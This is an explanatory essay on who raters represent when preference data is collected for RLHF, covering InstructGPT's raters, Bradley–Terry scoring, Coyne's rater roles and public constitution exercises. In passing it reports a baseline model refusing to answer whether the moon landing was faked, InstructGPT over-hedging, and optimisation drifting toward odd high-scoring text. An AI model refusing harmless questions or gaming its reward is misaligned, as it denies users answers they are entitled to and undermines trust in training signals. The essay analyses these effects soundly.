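# Who raters stand in for when collecting preference data for AI training

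## How preference data is made, and the people involved

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing. The resulting model can write fluently but does not reliably do what a user wants, so developers train it further. Part of this later training uses preference data, or records of which of two or more answers to the same request a person judged better. That person is usually a rater (also called a labeller, annotator or crowdworker), whom the developer pays or asks to judge the model's outputs. The best-known way to train on preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

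Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, gives two reasons for asking people to compare answers instead of writing good ones for the model to copy. Judging is far easier than writing, and many requests (which poem is better, which tone is kinder) have no correct answer to check against. AI companies still collect preference data. In its July 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Google (2026) lists human-preference data in a public summary of what its Gemini models train on, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists it too, though the phrase could refer to preferences from paid raters or from users.

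Companies publish little about who these people are. Anthropic's passage on its crowd workers covers pay and working conditions, and Lambert calls the collection and processing of such data the most opaque part of a modern training pipeline. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives an unusually full account. It describes how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions. The model is long obsolete, but the account of who did what is still worth reading closely.

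### One comparison from start to finish

Ouyang and colleagues give sample prompts modelled on real traffic, one of which asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. Suppose a real person typed it into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, where OpenAI notified users that their prompts could be used for training. OpenAI removed near-duplicates and personal details from the prompts it collected, and kept at most 200 from any one user. A model then generated several answers to each prompt. Say answer A suggests changes within the person's current job, and answer B suggests looking for a new one.

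The rater sees the prompt and the answers on a screen, and has never met the person who wrote the prompt. She grades each answer from 1 to 7, ticks a set of yes-or-no boxes (does it follow the instruction, does it give harmful advice) and ranks the answers. Of these, the next stage uses the ranking. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and software broke each ranking into pairs. One ranking of four answers therefore produced 6 comparisons, and one of nine produced 36, minus any ties. Such a dataset contains many more comparisons than rankings.

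The pairs train a reward model, a second language model with its output changed from text to a single number. Training adjusts it until the answers that raters preferred tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. After this the process needs no more human labels. The original language model receives a customer's prompt, writes an answer and gets a score from the reward model, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts it towards answers that score well. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this stage. It also subtracted a penalty from each score, so that the quantity to maximise was

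r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, π(y) is the probability that the model under training gives to that answer, π₀(y) is the probability that the model gave it before this stage, and β, which OpenAI set at 0.02, controls the size of the penalty. The penalty discourages the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well.

The rater is no longer involved by then. Her choice of A has slightly shifted the scores, and through them it affects the answers other people get to unrelated questions. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that direct preference optimisation, an increasingly popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning but trains on the same kind of preference data.

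### The formula that turns choices into scores

To get from choices to scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives to the two answers, for the same prompt; exp is the exponential function; and P is the predicted probability that a rater will pick A. If the scores are equal, P is one half. If A leads by 1 point, P is about 73%, and if A leads by 2 it is about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. (OpenAI fixed the zero point by giving the raters' own written answers an average score of 0.)

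Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The error for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the error is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if she picked B. Training reduces the average error over all the pairs, so a rater who judged a thousand prompts has roughly ten times as much influence on the scores as one who judged a hundred.

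The formula has no term for the person judging, and it uses one scoring function for everyone. Suppose raters pick A over B three times in four. The formula fits this by scoring A about 1.1 points higher, whether every rater leans mildly towards A or three quarters of them firmly want A and the rest firmly want B. In the second case, the reward model will score B lower than A even for people who would choose B every time.

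*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual method as assuming that each pair of answers has one stable probability of preference, and that disagreement among raters is noise that will average out given enough labels. The paper adds a term s to the formula for the rater's state while working, such as fatigue or distress, so that the scores become r(A | s) and r(B | s). A reward model without that term learns an average over whatever states the raters were in, and if many of them were worn down in the same way, more labels will not remove the effect. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but has not yet measured an effect. The algebra would be the same if s stood for a rater's country, age, or knowledge of the subject.

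Putting the missing term back would often be hard. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the RLHF datasets available for analysis typically contain prompts, answers and labels, often with timestamps, but only sometimes include rater identifiers. According to Lambert, the single score reflects the rater's psychology and culture and the interface she used, as well as the answer's helpfulness, honesty, tone and length.

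### The people behind "human preferences"

Which humans, then? The phrase covers at least six groups, and their contributions to the InstructGPT data were very unequal.

| Group | Who they are | What they put into the InstructGPT data |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | The researchers who set up the training, and their company | Instructions to raters, the choice of raters, rulings on hard cases |
| Raters | About 40 contractors | The rankings, written sample answers, and some of the prompts |
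| Prompt authors | Whoever wrote a given request | The wording of the request |
| Business customers | Firms that build products on the model | Prompts that their staff tried in the Playground |
| End users | People who use the model, or a product built on it, for their own purposes | Their own prompts, if they used the Playground; nothing directly, if they used a customer's product |
| Others affected | People who live with the effects of the model without using it | Nothing |

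One person can hold several of these roles. The person with the stale career was both prompt author and end user. Raters were often prompt authors too. They wrote 6,623 of the 33,207 prompts OpenAI used to train its reward model, and 11,295 of the 12,725 used in the earlier stage, when the model learned to imitate answers that raters had written. The entry for end users follows from a decision about consent. OpenAI took users' prompts only from the Playground, where it could show a notice, and none from customers' live products, so someone chatting with a shop's assistant built on the model had no direct part in the data.

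Another sample prompt from Ouyang and colleagues shows how the interests can diverge. It introduces a friendly AI assistant, has a person tell the assistant that he would like to cancel his subscription, and stops where the reply should begin. A developer trying out a product probably wrote it. The firm may want to keep the subscriber, while he wants to cancel in one message. A reply that tries to persuade him to stay might be better for the firm but worse for him, and the rater has to choose a reply without knowing which of them she is choosing for.

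### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

Ouyang and colleagues address the problem in a section titled "Who are we aligning to?". They name the raters first, since they produced the labels. OpenAI hired the raters through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The paper describes them as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Only 19 raters answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest came from seven other countries, so "Southeast Asia" seems to include Bangladesh. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. One respondent more or fewer would change any of these percentages by about five points.

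Two raters who judged the same item agreed about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between two answers at random. About one comparison in four might therefore have gone the other way with a different rater. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by a single person, so for most items the data cannot show which ones. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and adds that even where disagreement is visible, the average preference may be the wrong thing to learn. If a text mainly affects a minority group, OpenAI suggests, one might want to give that group's raters more weight.

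The researchers also acknowledge that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and, by proxy, to those of OpenAI. They wrote the instructions that raters followed, answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room, and had selected raters partly for agreeing with them. The raters' choices therefore reflected the researchers' preferences to some degree.

OpenAI's customers are the third group. They ranked no responses, but their prompts determined what the raters ranked, so the data reflects what the customers thought worth asking for. A customer's wishes may also conflict with those of its own users. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" gives the example of a customer that wants to maximise the time users spend on its platform. The paper also states that these customers did not represent all current or potential users of language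 models, let alone everyone the models affect. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which skewed the group towards their acquaintances. At least 96% of the data was in English.

Raters could not see the context in which a prompt or an answer would appear. According to the paper, a user may therefore have meant one thing and the rater, with only the prompt to go on, may have understood another. A change OpenAI made during the project suggests that this was a real difficulty. OpenAI at first asked raters whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how somebody would use the output. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the text contained violent content. OpenAI kept the central question of which answer is better, although that also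 depends on how the answer will be used.

In OpenAI's main evaluation, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. This is strong evidence that the method gave raters more of what they liked, and OpenAI found similar preferences among other raters who had produced none of the training data. It is only indirect evidence about the users whose prompts were being answered, because the main evaluation did not ask them. The InstructGPT paper claims only that the technique can align a model to a specific group of people for a specific application, and it explicitly does not claim that researchers, raters or customers are the right source of preferences.

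Every developer who collects preference data has to decide whom to hire, what to ask, how to check the answers and how to combine them. Coyne argues that it is hard to judge these decisions until it is clear why a rater's judgement should count. A rater might be acting on the company's behalf, providing evidence about what is true or what users want, or casting something like a vote.

A rater may have every right to judge an answer and still not know enough to judge it well. For example, she may misread a stranger's one-line question about a career. She may also have no view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often give an answer without holding a settled opinion. In two RLHF datasets, they found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. So the choice of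 who stays in the pool can change the labels, and a developer who has chosen a pool still needs a way to check whether forty contractors pick the answers that users would have picked.

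## What a rater's judgement counts for: the designers' view, evidence, or a vote

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain a line from a popular song, and the chatbot quotes the line in full, including a slur. Of ten raters asked whether the answer is offensive, six say no and four say yes. Whether those four are mistaken, give useful information, or are simply outvoted depends on what the developer hired the raters to do, which developers seldom spell out.

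Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. In extension, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. Designers can overrule a label they dislike, because it is only an estimate of what they would have said. In evidence, raters give the designers new information, either about the world (for example, that an answer gets the dose of a medicine wrong) or about what some community thinks and wants. Designers may still disagree with the raters, but it would be irrational to ignore them. In authority, raters help to decide how the system behaves because of who they are, roughly as members of a legislature do. People can have a reason to comply with a legislature without thinking it is right.

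### The song under each role

Each role calls for different raters, questions and checks. Coyne's recommendations apply to the song roughly as follows, with evidence split in two because facts and preferences need different treatment.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the labels | What to do with a 6–4 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would; drop those who diverge too much | Does this answer fit company policy on offensive language? | Compare labels with the designers' own, or with each other | Take the majority answer and treat the rest as error |
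| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Given what you know, would this answer hurt anyone? | See how far raters agree | Usually take the majority answer |
| Evidence about preferences | A sample that resembles the community, or people who read it well | Would the community find this offensive? | Avoid both agreement scores and designers' labels | Keep the proportion |
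| Authority | A random or representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Avoid both agreement scores and designers' labels | Apply a fair rule, with majority rule as a starting point |

If company policy allows an answer to quote a slur in order to explain it, then under extension the four raters who objected have misapplied the policy. The developer can correct them and dismiss any who keep misapplying it. Low agreement is a warning sign, since all the raters are trying to apply the same policy. Coyne adds that complaints about an unrepresentative pool are misplaced here. Raters picked to think like the designers will probably resemble them in other ways too.

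Agreement also matters when raters report on facts, but for a different reason. If raters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is right more often than any one of them (Condorcet's jury theorem). With eleven raters, the majority is right about 75% of the time if each rater is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time, so the choice of raters matters a great deal. Whether the quoted slur hurts people is at least partly a factual question, and the people it targets may notice harms that others miss. For questions like this, Coyne thinks it is more important for a pool to have a wide range of relevant experience than to match the population's proportions.

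If the developer instead wants to know the community's preferences, and the ten raters resemble that community, their votes suggest that about 40% of it would take offence, though ten people give only a very rough estimate. Labelling the answer "not offensive" discards that information. Information can also be lost when raters compare two answers. Suppose they split 6–4 between the answer with the slur and one without it. If training uses all ten votes, the Bradley–Terry formula settles on a gap of about 0.4 points between the two scores. If it uses only the majority's choice, training keeps pushing the scores apart, as it would if all ten raters had agreed.

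For this case, Coyne suggests asking raters what the community would think. That wording suits raters who are good at judging a community's views, but with a representative sample it could hide disagreement. If all ten raters correctly guess that most people would not mind, all ten would answer no, and the data would not show the offended 40%. It would be better to ask such a sample for its own reactions and count them.

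If raters have authority, a six-to-four vote is a decision, and it gives the developer a reason to let the model quote the slur even if its own staff would rather it did not. Coyne takes majority rule as the usual default. The losing side has more reason to accept it when there are many votes and it can expect to win some of them. The same four people have little such reason if they lose every time, as they might if the slur targets them. Coyne therefore allows some groups to be given extra weight. One existing method, jury learning, lets the developer choose which groups decide and in what proportions.

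### Combinations that fail

Coyne calls it inconsistent to combine authority, where raters speak for the public, with extension, where they apply the designers' views. Raters can speak for the public only if they are independent of the designers. A developer removes that independence by choosing raters who agree with it, training them on its own worked examples and overruling them when they disagree.

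Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because a rater cannot aim at both the designers' opinion and the truth unless the two coincide. The exception is when the designers want raters to track something else, such as what the community considers offensive. Coyne calls such preferences nested, and holds that the developer should then choose raters for their grasp of community standards rather than for how closely they think like the designers.

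Evidence and authority are the easiest roles to combine. Coyne borrows the philosopher David Estlund's comparison to a jury, whose verdict people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random. But a rater who has to seek the truth and also speak for her constituents may find that the two conflict.

Coyne sees three kinds of failure when developers mix the roles without noticing. One is self-defeat, in which parts of the process work against each other. For example, a developer that wants labels to reflect a community's standards of offensiveness undermines that aim if it drops raters who disagree with its staff. Coyne finds a mild case in Anthropic's early RLHF work. Anthropic let lightly filtered crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, but it also kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, through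 which the researchers' views could influence the labels. Coyne concedes that this may have been a practical necessity, and the fault seems small.

Vague instructions cause fragmentation. Told only to judge whether the song answer is offensive, one rater may apply what she takes to be company policy, another may report his own reaction, and a third may guess at the public's. The 6–4 split then doesn't measure any one of these. Coyne thinks most instructions in the RLHF literature have this problem, including the one that told InstructGPT's raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". He suggests that it may partly explain why raters so often disagree, which is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it fairly easily by giving two groups of raters the same answers with differently worded questions and comparing how much the raters in each group agree.

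Misattribution occurs when a company misleads the public about who shaped its model, for example by crediting independent experts or representatives of the public when its own staff kept control of the important choices. Coyne finds this especially troubling because responsibility appears to shift to the raters along with the credit, so the company can blame them if the model does harm.

### Was InstructGPT an extension of its designers?

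Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension. The researchers' own account of whose preferences they were following supports this, as does their screening of raters, which used a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers. But OpenAI also told the raters to follow the user's intention. The person who asked for five ideas about a stale career had an intention that did not depend on OpenAI's opinion.

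The exception for nested preferences seems to cover this case, because the designers wanted raters to work out what somebody else meant. By Coyne's own rule, OpenAI should then have looked for raters who were good at interpreting requests. Agreement with the researchers would matter only to the extent that the researchers were good at this themselves. They may well have been, but the screening compared raters with the researchers, not with the users who had written the prompts.

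"Extension" fairly describes who had the last word. If a rater and a researcher read a request differently, the researcher's reading won, and the user had no way to object. The word describes less well what raters were supposed to consider, because OpenAI had asked them to choose the answer the user seemed to want, even if they preferred another and suspected that OpenAI did too.

The same exception weakens one of Coyne's criticisms. OpenAI tested applicants on spotting sensitive speech and asked them how well they could identify it for different groups. Coyne considers this self-defeating because it looks like a search for independent evidence, and he does not think any workable mixture of roles explains it. But designers who know they will miss some insults can sensibly want raters who will catch them, and that preference concerns something outside the designers' own minds.

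The scheme also doesn't fit a single user with a single request very well. When Coyne writes about evidence of preferences, he means a community's preferences, and the authority he describes comes from representing the population. But a user is usually the best source on what she wanted, and arguably has some right to decide what counts as a good answer to her own question. Much preference data concerns requests like hers, and it would be odd to judge the answers by polling the public.

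### Choosing a role for each question

Coyne's advice to developers depends on the question the rater has to answer. Some questions, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, have answers that hold whatever anyone believes, and for these the developer needs evidence from people who know. Other answers depend on what a community believes or values. Coyne puts offensiveness in this group and recommends evidence about preferences. On a third kind of question, reasonable people go on disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter. Raters' judgements can't serve as evidence there because there is no fact for them to support, so the developer must choose between extension and authority.

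One argument for extension is that a company owns its product and has an interest in how it talks to people. Coyne would therefore let the designers decide whether a model sounds excited or neutral, perhaps with some evidence about what customers like. Extension also keeps responsibility clearly with the company. Its drawback is that a few unelected people make decisions that affect a great many others, and for political controversies Coyne prefers authority. His example is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but whether to decline is a separate question, and he thinks developers should seek binding input on it from the community.

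A single process will therefore not suit everything developers want from a model. Coyne recommends breaking broad values such as helpfulness and harmlessness into narrower ones, each with its own raters, instructions, checks and way of combining labels. This would cost more and leave the developer to decide how much each narrower value should count in the final training. Coyne acknowledges the difficulty, but replies that any process with a single reward signal already contains such weights, and that developers can ask his three questions about the weights too. The first point is convincing, but the second leaves open who chooses the people who set the weights. The company will make that choice unless it limits its own power to do so.

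Even a case as small as the song needs evidence and then a decision. A survey could establish that 40% of a community would take offence, but not whether the model should quote the line. Either the company or the public would then have to decide how much offence is worth accepting for the sake of a clear explanation, and reasonable people seem likely to keep disagreeing about that.

### Resembling the public and acting for it

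Authority depends on raters representing the public, and "represent" has more than one meaning. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, describe "representative" as a foundational yet ambiguous word, long contested in both statistics and politics. They cite the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who connects representativeness with descriptive likeness, the sense in which a group represents a population by resembling it. To represent people can also mean to act for them with their authorisation, as a lawyer does for a client she may not resemble. Pitkin distinguishes the two senses in her 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*. A well-drawn polling sample represents a country only in the first sense, because it has no authorisation to act on the country's behalf.

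If raters' judgements are used as evidence about a population's preferences, the raters only need to react as that population would. Nobody needs to have appointed them. Having the authority to decide for the population seems to require something more, and it is not obvious that paid raters following a company's instructions have that authority.

Coyne agrees that a lone rater has no authority merely because of her job. He sets two conditions for a group of raters to have authority. They must be a random or representative selection from the population, and he cites in support philosophers who would choose legislators by lot. The company must also consent to their authority over it, though this consent may be implicit in how it sets up the role and words the instructions. One objection is that raters cannot have independent authority when the designers run the process and the raters answer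 to them. Coyne replies that organisations often create bodies that act independently of them or even supervise them, as governments do with independent agencies. Designers can choose the values and the counting rule and then, in principle, leave the raters to judge independently.

People can be paid and instructed and still have authority. Jurors often receive a fee and follow a judge's directions, and their verdicts still bind. An independent agency's authority typically rests on a law that the government cannot set aside each time it dislikes a decision. But a company that can discard labels, replace raters or decline to train on the result has not yet delegated any authority to them.

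Another difficulty is that the consent that matters in Coyne's account is the company's, while the public that will live with the model has authorised no one. A legislature chosen by lot would presumably rest on a constitution that citizens had some part in accepting, but a thousand survey respondents have no such backing, however closely they match the census. A company could still bind itself to follow the respondents' decision. That would be a real transfer of power, but the company would have chosen who received it.

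### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, trains a model on written principles. A language model replaces the rater in deciding which of two answers better fits a principle, so most of the human influence lies in choosing the principles, which Anthropic's employees had done. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, drafted an alternative list with a sample of the public.

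Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography. PureSpectrum's tools did not allow the researchers to include race. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Anthropic added this filter because people in pilots without it had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed the filter would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker condition than having discussed generative AI in the past month. The participants were probably similar to other Americans in age and income but a good deal more interested in AI.

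They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators at CIP removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and things that the training could not achieve, which left 275. Polis then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and Huang and colleagues scored each statement s by what they call group-aware consensus:

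GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Each P is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723. Before they cleaned the data, group A had 708 members and group B had 386. If 95% of group A and 50% of group B agreed with a statement, about 79% of all participants would agree with it, but its score would be 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, too low to be kept.

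*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose would govern. That is a little unfair, since the formula gives the smaller group something close to a veto. But the objection holds for anyone whose views neither group represents. If 5% of each group object strongly to a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores about 0.90 and passes easily.

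The veto tended to keep questions that divided the participants out of the public's constitution, although those are the questions that seem to need a vote most. For example, Anthropic reports leaving out a statement that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, because the groups did not agree on either.

Anthropic trained two small research models that differed only in their constitutions, one its own and the other the public's. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, and the public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues found that the two models scored almost the same on tests of language understanding (72.3% and 72.4%) and arithmetic (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions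 tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

On questions from American opinion surveys, the public's model was 2 to 3 points less similar to every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The model thus resembled the public slightly less, even though its rules came from a sample that resembled the public. People may not want a chatbot to share their politics, so similarity of opinion is a poor measure of whether a model follows the rules they would choose for it.

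The two organisations made many of the decisions themselves. They chose whom to count as the public, and they chose the filter, the moderation rules and the formula. They set the cut-off to give the public's list 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's list. They merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions to a model, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Huang and colleagues also mention that both models learned helpfulness from the same human feedback data, so raters' preferences still influenced the public's model, along with the public's rules.

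Anthropic published these choices as a list of subjective judgement calls, which is a good defence against the charge of misattribution. In a policy memo, Anthropic (2023) also claims that the method increases accountability. That is harder to defend, because nothing in the process obliged the company to use the public's constitution or gave participants a way to enforce it. Anthropic later added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

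### OpenAI's collective alignment

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI used about 1,000 people's rankings of answers to derive changes to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had picked because people might reasonably differ over the best answer. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices.

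To find out where the participants disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI had one of its GPT-5 models rank the same answers by the Spec's rules. The participants' rankings matched the model's about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from a match between the written rules and public opinion.

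Researchers and a reasoning model drafted changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, one adopted change clarifies that models may write political content for a broad audience whatever the politician, party or campaign, provided the content does not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. Many participants also favoured more tailored political content, and a large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OwnYourAI reports that OpenAI did not adopt the proposal on tailored content because of the risk of large-scale political targeting, and deferred the one on erotica until it had done more work on safeguards.

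In Coyne's terms, this was evidence about preferences. If the participants had held authority, they could have been outvoted, but an internal review could not simply have set their view aside. OpenAI did have a respectable reason for setting it aside, because each participant had judged only single answers to single prompts. Someone may be happy with one tailored political message and still object to a campaign that sends ten million of them, and rankings of individual answers cannot reveal that objection. OpenAI acknowledges this limit, and also that it did not take its final proposals back to the participants to ask whether it had understood them correctly.

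OpenAI opens its account by stating that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone, but OpenAI alone chose the prompts, inferred the rules and made every final decision. It acknowledges this and lists legitimacy among the exercise's limitations, so this is at worst a mild case of misattribution.

### Later exercises

OpenAI's next step still treated raters' judgements as evidence. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) presented a way to express the values behind a crowd's rankings of answers to contested prompts as written criteria that others can inspect. Scores based on these criteria predicted human rankings that had not been used to produce the criteria. The criteria give a developer richer evidence than rankings alone, because two people may prefer the same answer for incompatible reasons, but they give the crowd no more say over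 the result.

Outside the companies, CIP launched the Global Dialogues programme in February 2025 to collect views from around the world on what people want from AI. CIP's *Democracy and AI* describes turning such views into evaluations for AI companies and governments to adopt. The public would then influence AI through tests of finished models, though companies still decide whether to adopt them.

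In November and December 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans, about fifty times as many as took part in 2023, but asked a less specific question, about their attitudes to AI. Its 2026 constitution for Claude was developed differently. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that experts from fields including law, psychology and philosophy helped write it. Anthropic treats the constitution as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave, and any other training has to be consistent with it.

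## How a rater judges for a user who is not there

A public vote can help settle general rules, but most preference data concerns one person's request, and the rater has to work out what that person would want. Suppose someone types "explain my blood test results" and pastes three lines from a lab report. Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, is slightly low. The red cells are smaller than usual, and ferritin, which reflects the body's iron stores, is very low.

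A model writes two answers. Answer A explains in plain words that the results suggest low iron, which is common and usually treatable, and advises seeing a doctor to find the cause. Answer B is longer and more technical. It explains how low iron shrinks red cells, why thalassaemia trait, an inherited condition, fits the results less well, and which causes doctors look for next, from heavy periods to bowel cancer.

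If a worried patient sent the request late at night, A is probably better, because B would leave him reading about bowel cancer with nobody to ask how likely it is. A nurse looking at her own results already knows everything in A and would choose B. A student who copied the request from a textbook exercise, including the word "my", would also choose B because he needs the reasoning. All three typed the same words, so no ranking of A and B is right for all of them.

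### From reading the request to choosing an answer

The rater has only the text in front of her. The nurse may have mentioned her job two messages earlier, or in a conversation last week. The rater also may not understand everything she reads. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's raters to skip items that needed expertise they lacked, though Ouyang and colleagues report that some used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they did not speak.

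Next the rater infers what the user needs. OpenAI asked raters to do their best to work out what the user intended, and to skip requests where the task was very unclear. Skipping keeps some bad guesses out of the data, but it probably also means fewer labels for people who write unclearly or ask about specialised subjects, whose requests take the most interpreting. A rater would have no reason to skip the blood test request as unclear, because the task is obvious, but she still doesn't know whom the explanation is for.

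She also has to imagine where someone will use the answer. Ouyang and colleagues point out that abusive text could do harm in a public chatbot but help somebody building a filter for abuse. OpenAI partly addressed this by asking raters to tick a box if an answer would be inappropriate for a customer assistant. This gave all the raters the same setting to imagine, but it was often the wrong one, because nearly half of the prompts asked the model to generate a piece of text, such as a story, and only about 8% were chat.

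To weigh the answers, the rater needs to know something about the subject. If she has never heard of thalassaemia, she cannot tell whether B is right about it, and she may trust B for sounding expert or mark it down for being hard to follow. DeepMind tried to help with this in Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web, by showing raters the passage an answer relied on next to the answer itself (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). The evidence supported Sparrow's answers to factual questions 78% of the time, but raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether a statement was faithful to its evidence. Even when a rater can confirm B's claim about ferritin from a source, she still has to judge whether a frightened person should read it tonight.

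Finally, the rater can choose only among the answers on the screen. The best reply about the blood test might be a short, plain explanation with the technical detail underneath, or a question about who is asking. If the model wrote neither, she can't record that she wanted one. She also can't record that she is unsure who is asking. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but a tie would be misleading here because each of the three askers has a clear favourite.

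She never learns what happened afterwards. If the patient lay awake all night, nobody tells her, so she cannot learn from the mistake. Her feedback comes from the researchers, and with practice she may get better mainly at predicting them. (Hearing from the patient would not settle everything, because users can misjudge their own interests too.)

### Four ways to put the question

A developer can ask for this judgement in at least four ways, and each assumes that the rater knows something different.

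| Instruction | What the rater needs to know | Likely choice for the blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Say what you would want | Her own tastes, and how she would feel with these results | A or B, depending on how much medicine she knows |
| Say what this user wants | Who is asking, and why | Probably A, since "my" suggests a patient, but this is close to a guess |
| Say what most people would want | Who sends such requests, and in what proportions | A if most are patients, B if most are nurses or students |
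| Apply a written rule | What the rule means, and whether each answer meets it | Depends on the rule; a ban on medical advice might count against both |

A rater knows better than anyone what she would want, but this helps only if she resembles the user. Judging what this particular user would want comes closest to what the developer needs, but it requires knowledge that the rater usually cannot have.

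Judging what most people would want depends partly on statistics that the rater rarely has. Choosing the answer most people prefer can also be a mistake, because it ignores how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 60% of askers would prefer B, but only mildly, since a nurse who gets A can ask for more detail. If the other 40% would mind getting the wrong answer three times as much, A is the better choice overall (0.4 × 3 = 1.2, against 0.6 × 1 = 0.6).

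OpenAI's instructions to InstructGPT's raters mixed three of these approaches. A helpful answer followed the user's intention, which included answering the question "they meant to ask", even if they had asked it badly. Raters also had rules to apply. For example, an answer should not take "football" to mean American football, and it should not invent context. If someone asks for a polite reply to an email, the draft should not say that the writer is busy now but free next weekend. The rule against inventing context is harder to apply to the blood test, because any explanation has to assume something about how much its reader knows.

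For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. This replaces the user's wishes with the rater's own. It is a reasonable tiebreaker, but it gives the rater's tastes the most influence in close calls, where the user's preference is hardest to guess.

OpenAI also changed what it asked raters to prioritise. When raters labelled the training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. They could still favour an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not in high-stakes areas such as medical advice.

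Suppose a third answer to the blood test is clearer and fuller than the others but gets one cause of iron shortage wrong. A rater labelling training data might well have ranked it top, while a rater in the final evaluation should have marked it down. Both sets of rankings count as human preferences, although the raters were answering different questions. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that putting these first in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later.

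All 19 raters who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, but raters often disagreed with one another. However clear the instructions are, a rater can't learn from them who sent the request.

Instructions can also affect the model in unintended ways. OpenAI told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. Its answer to a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed was that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The person asking presumably wanted to hear that the pumpkin would burst.

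### Judging one rule at a time

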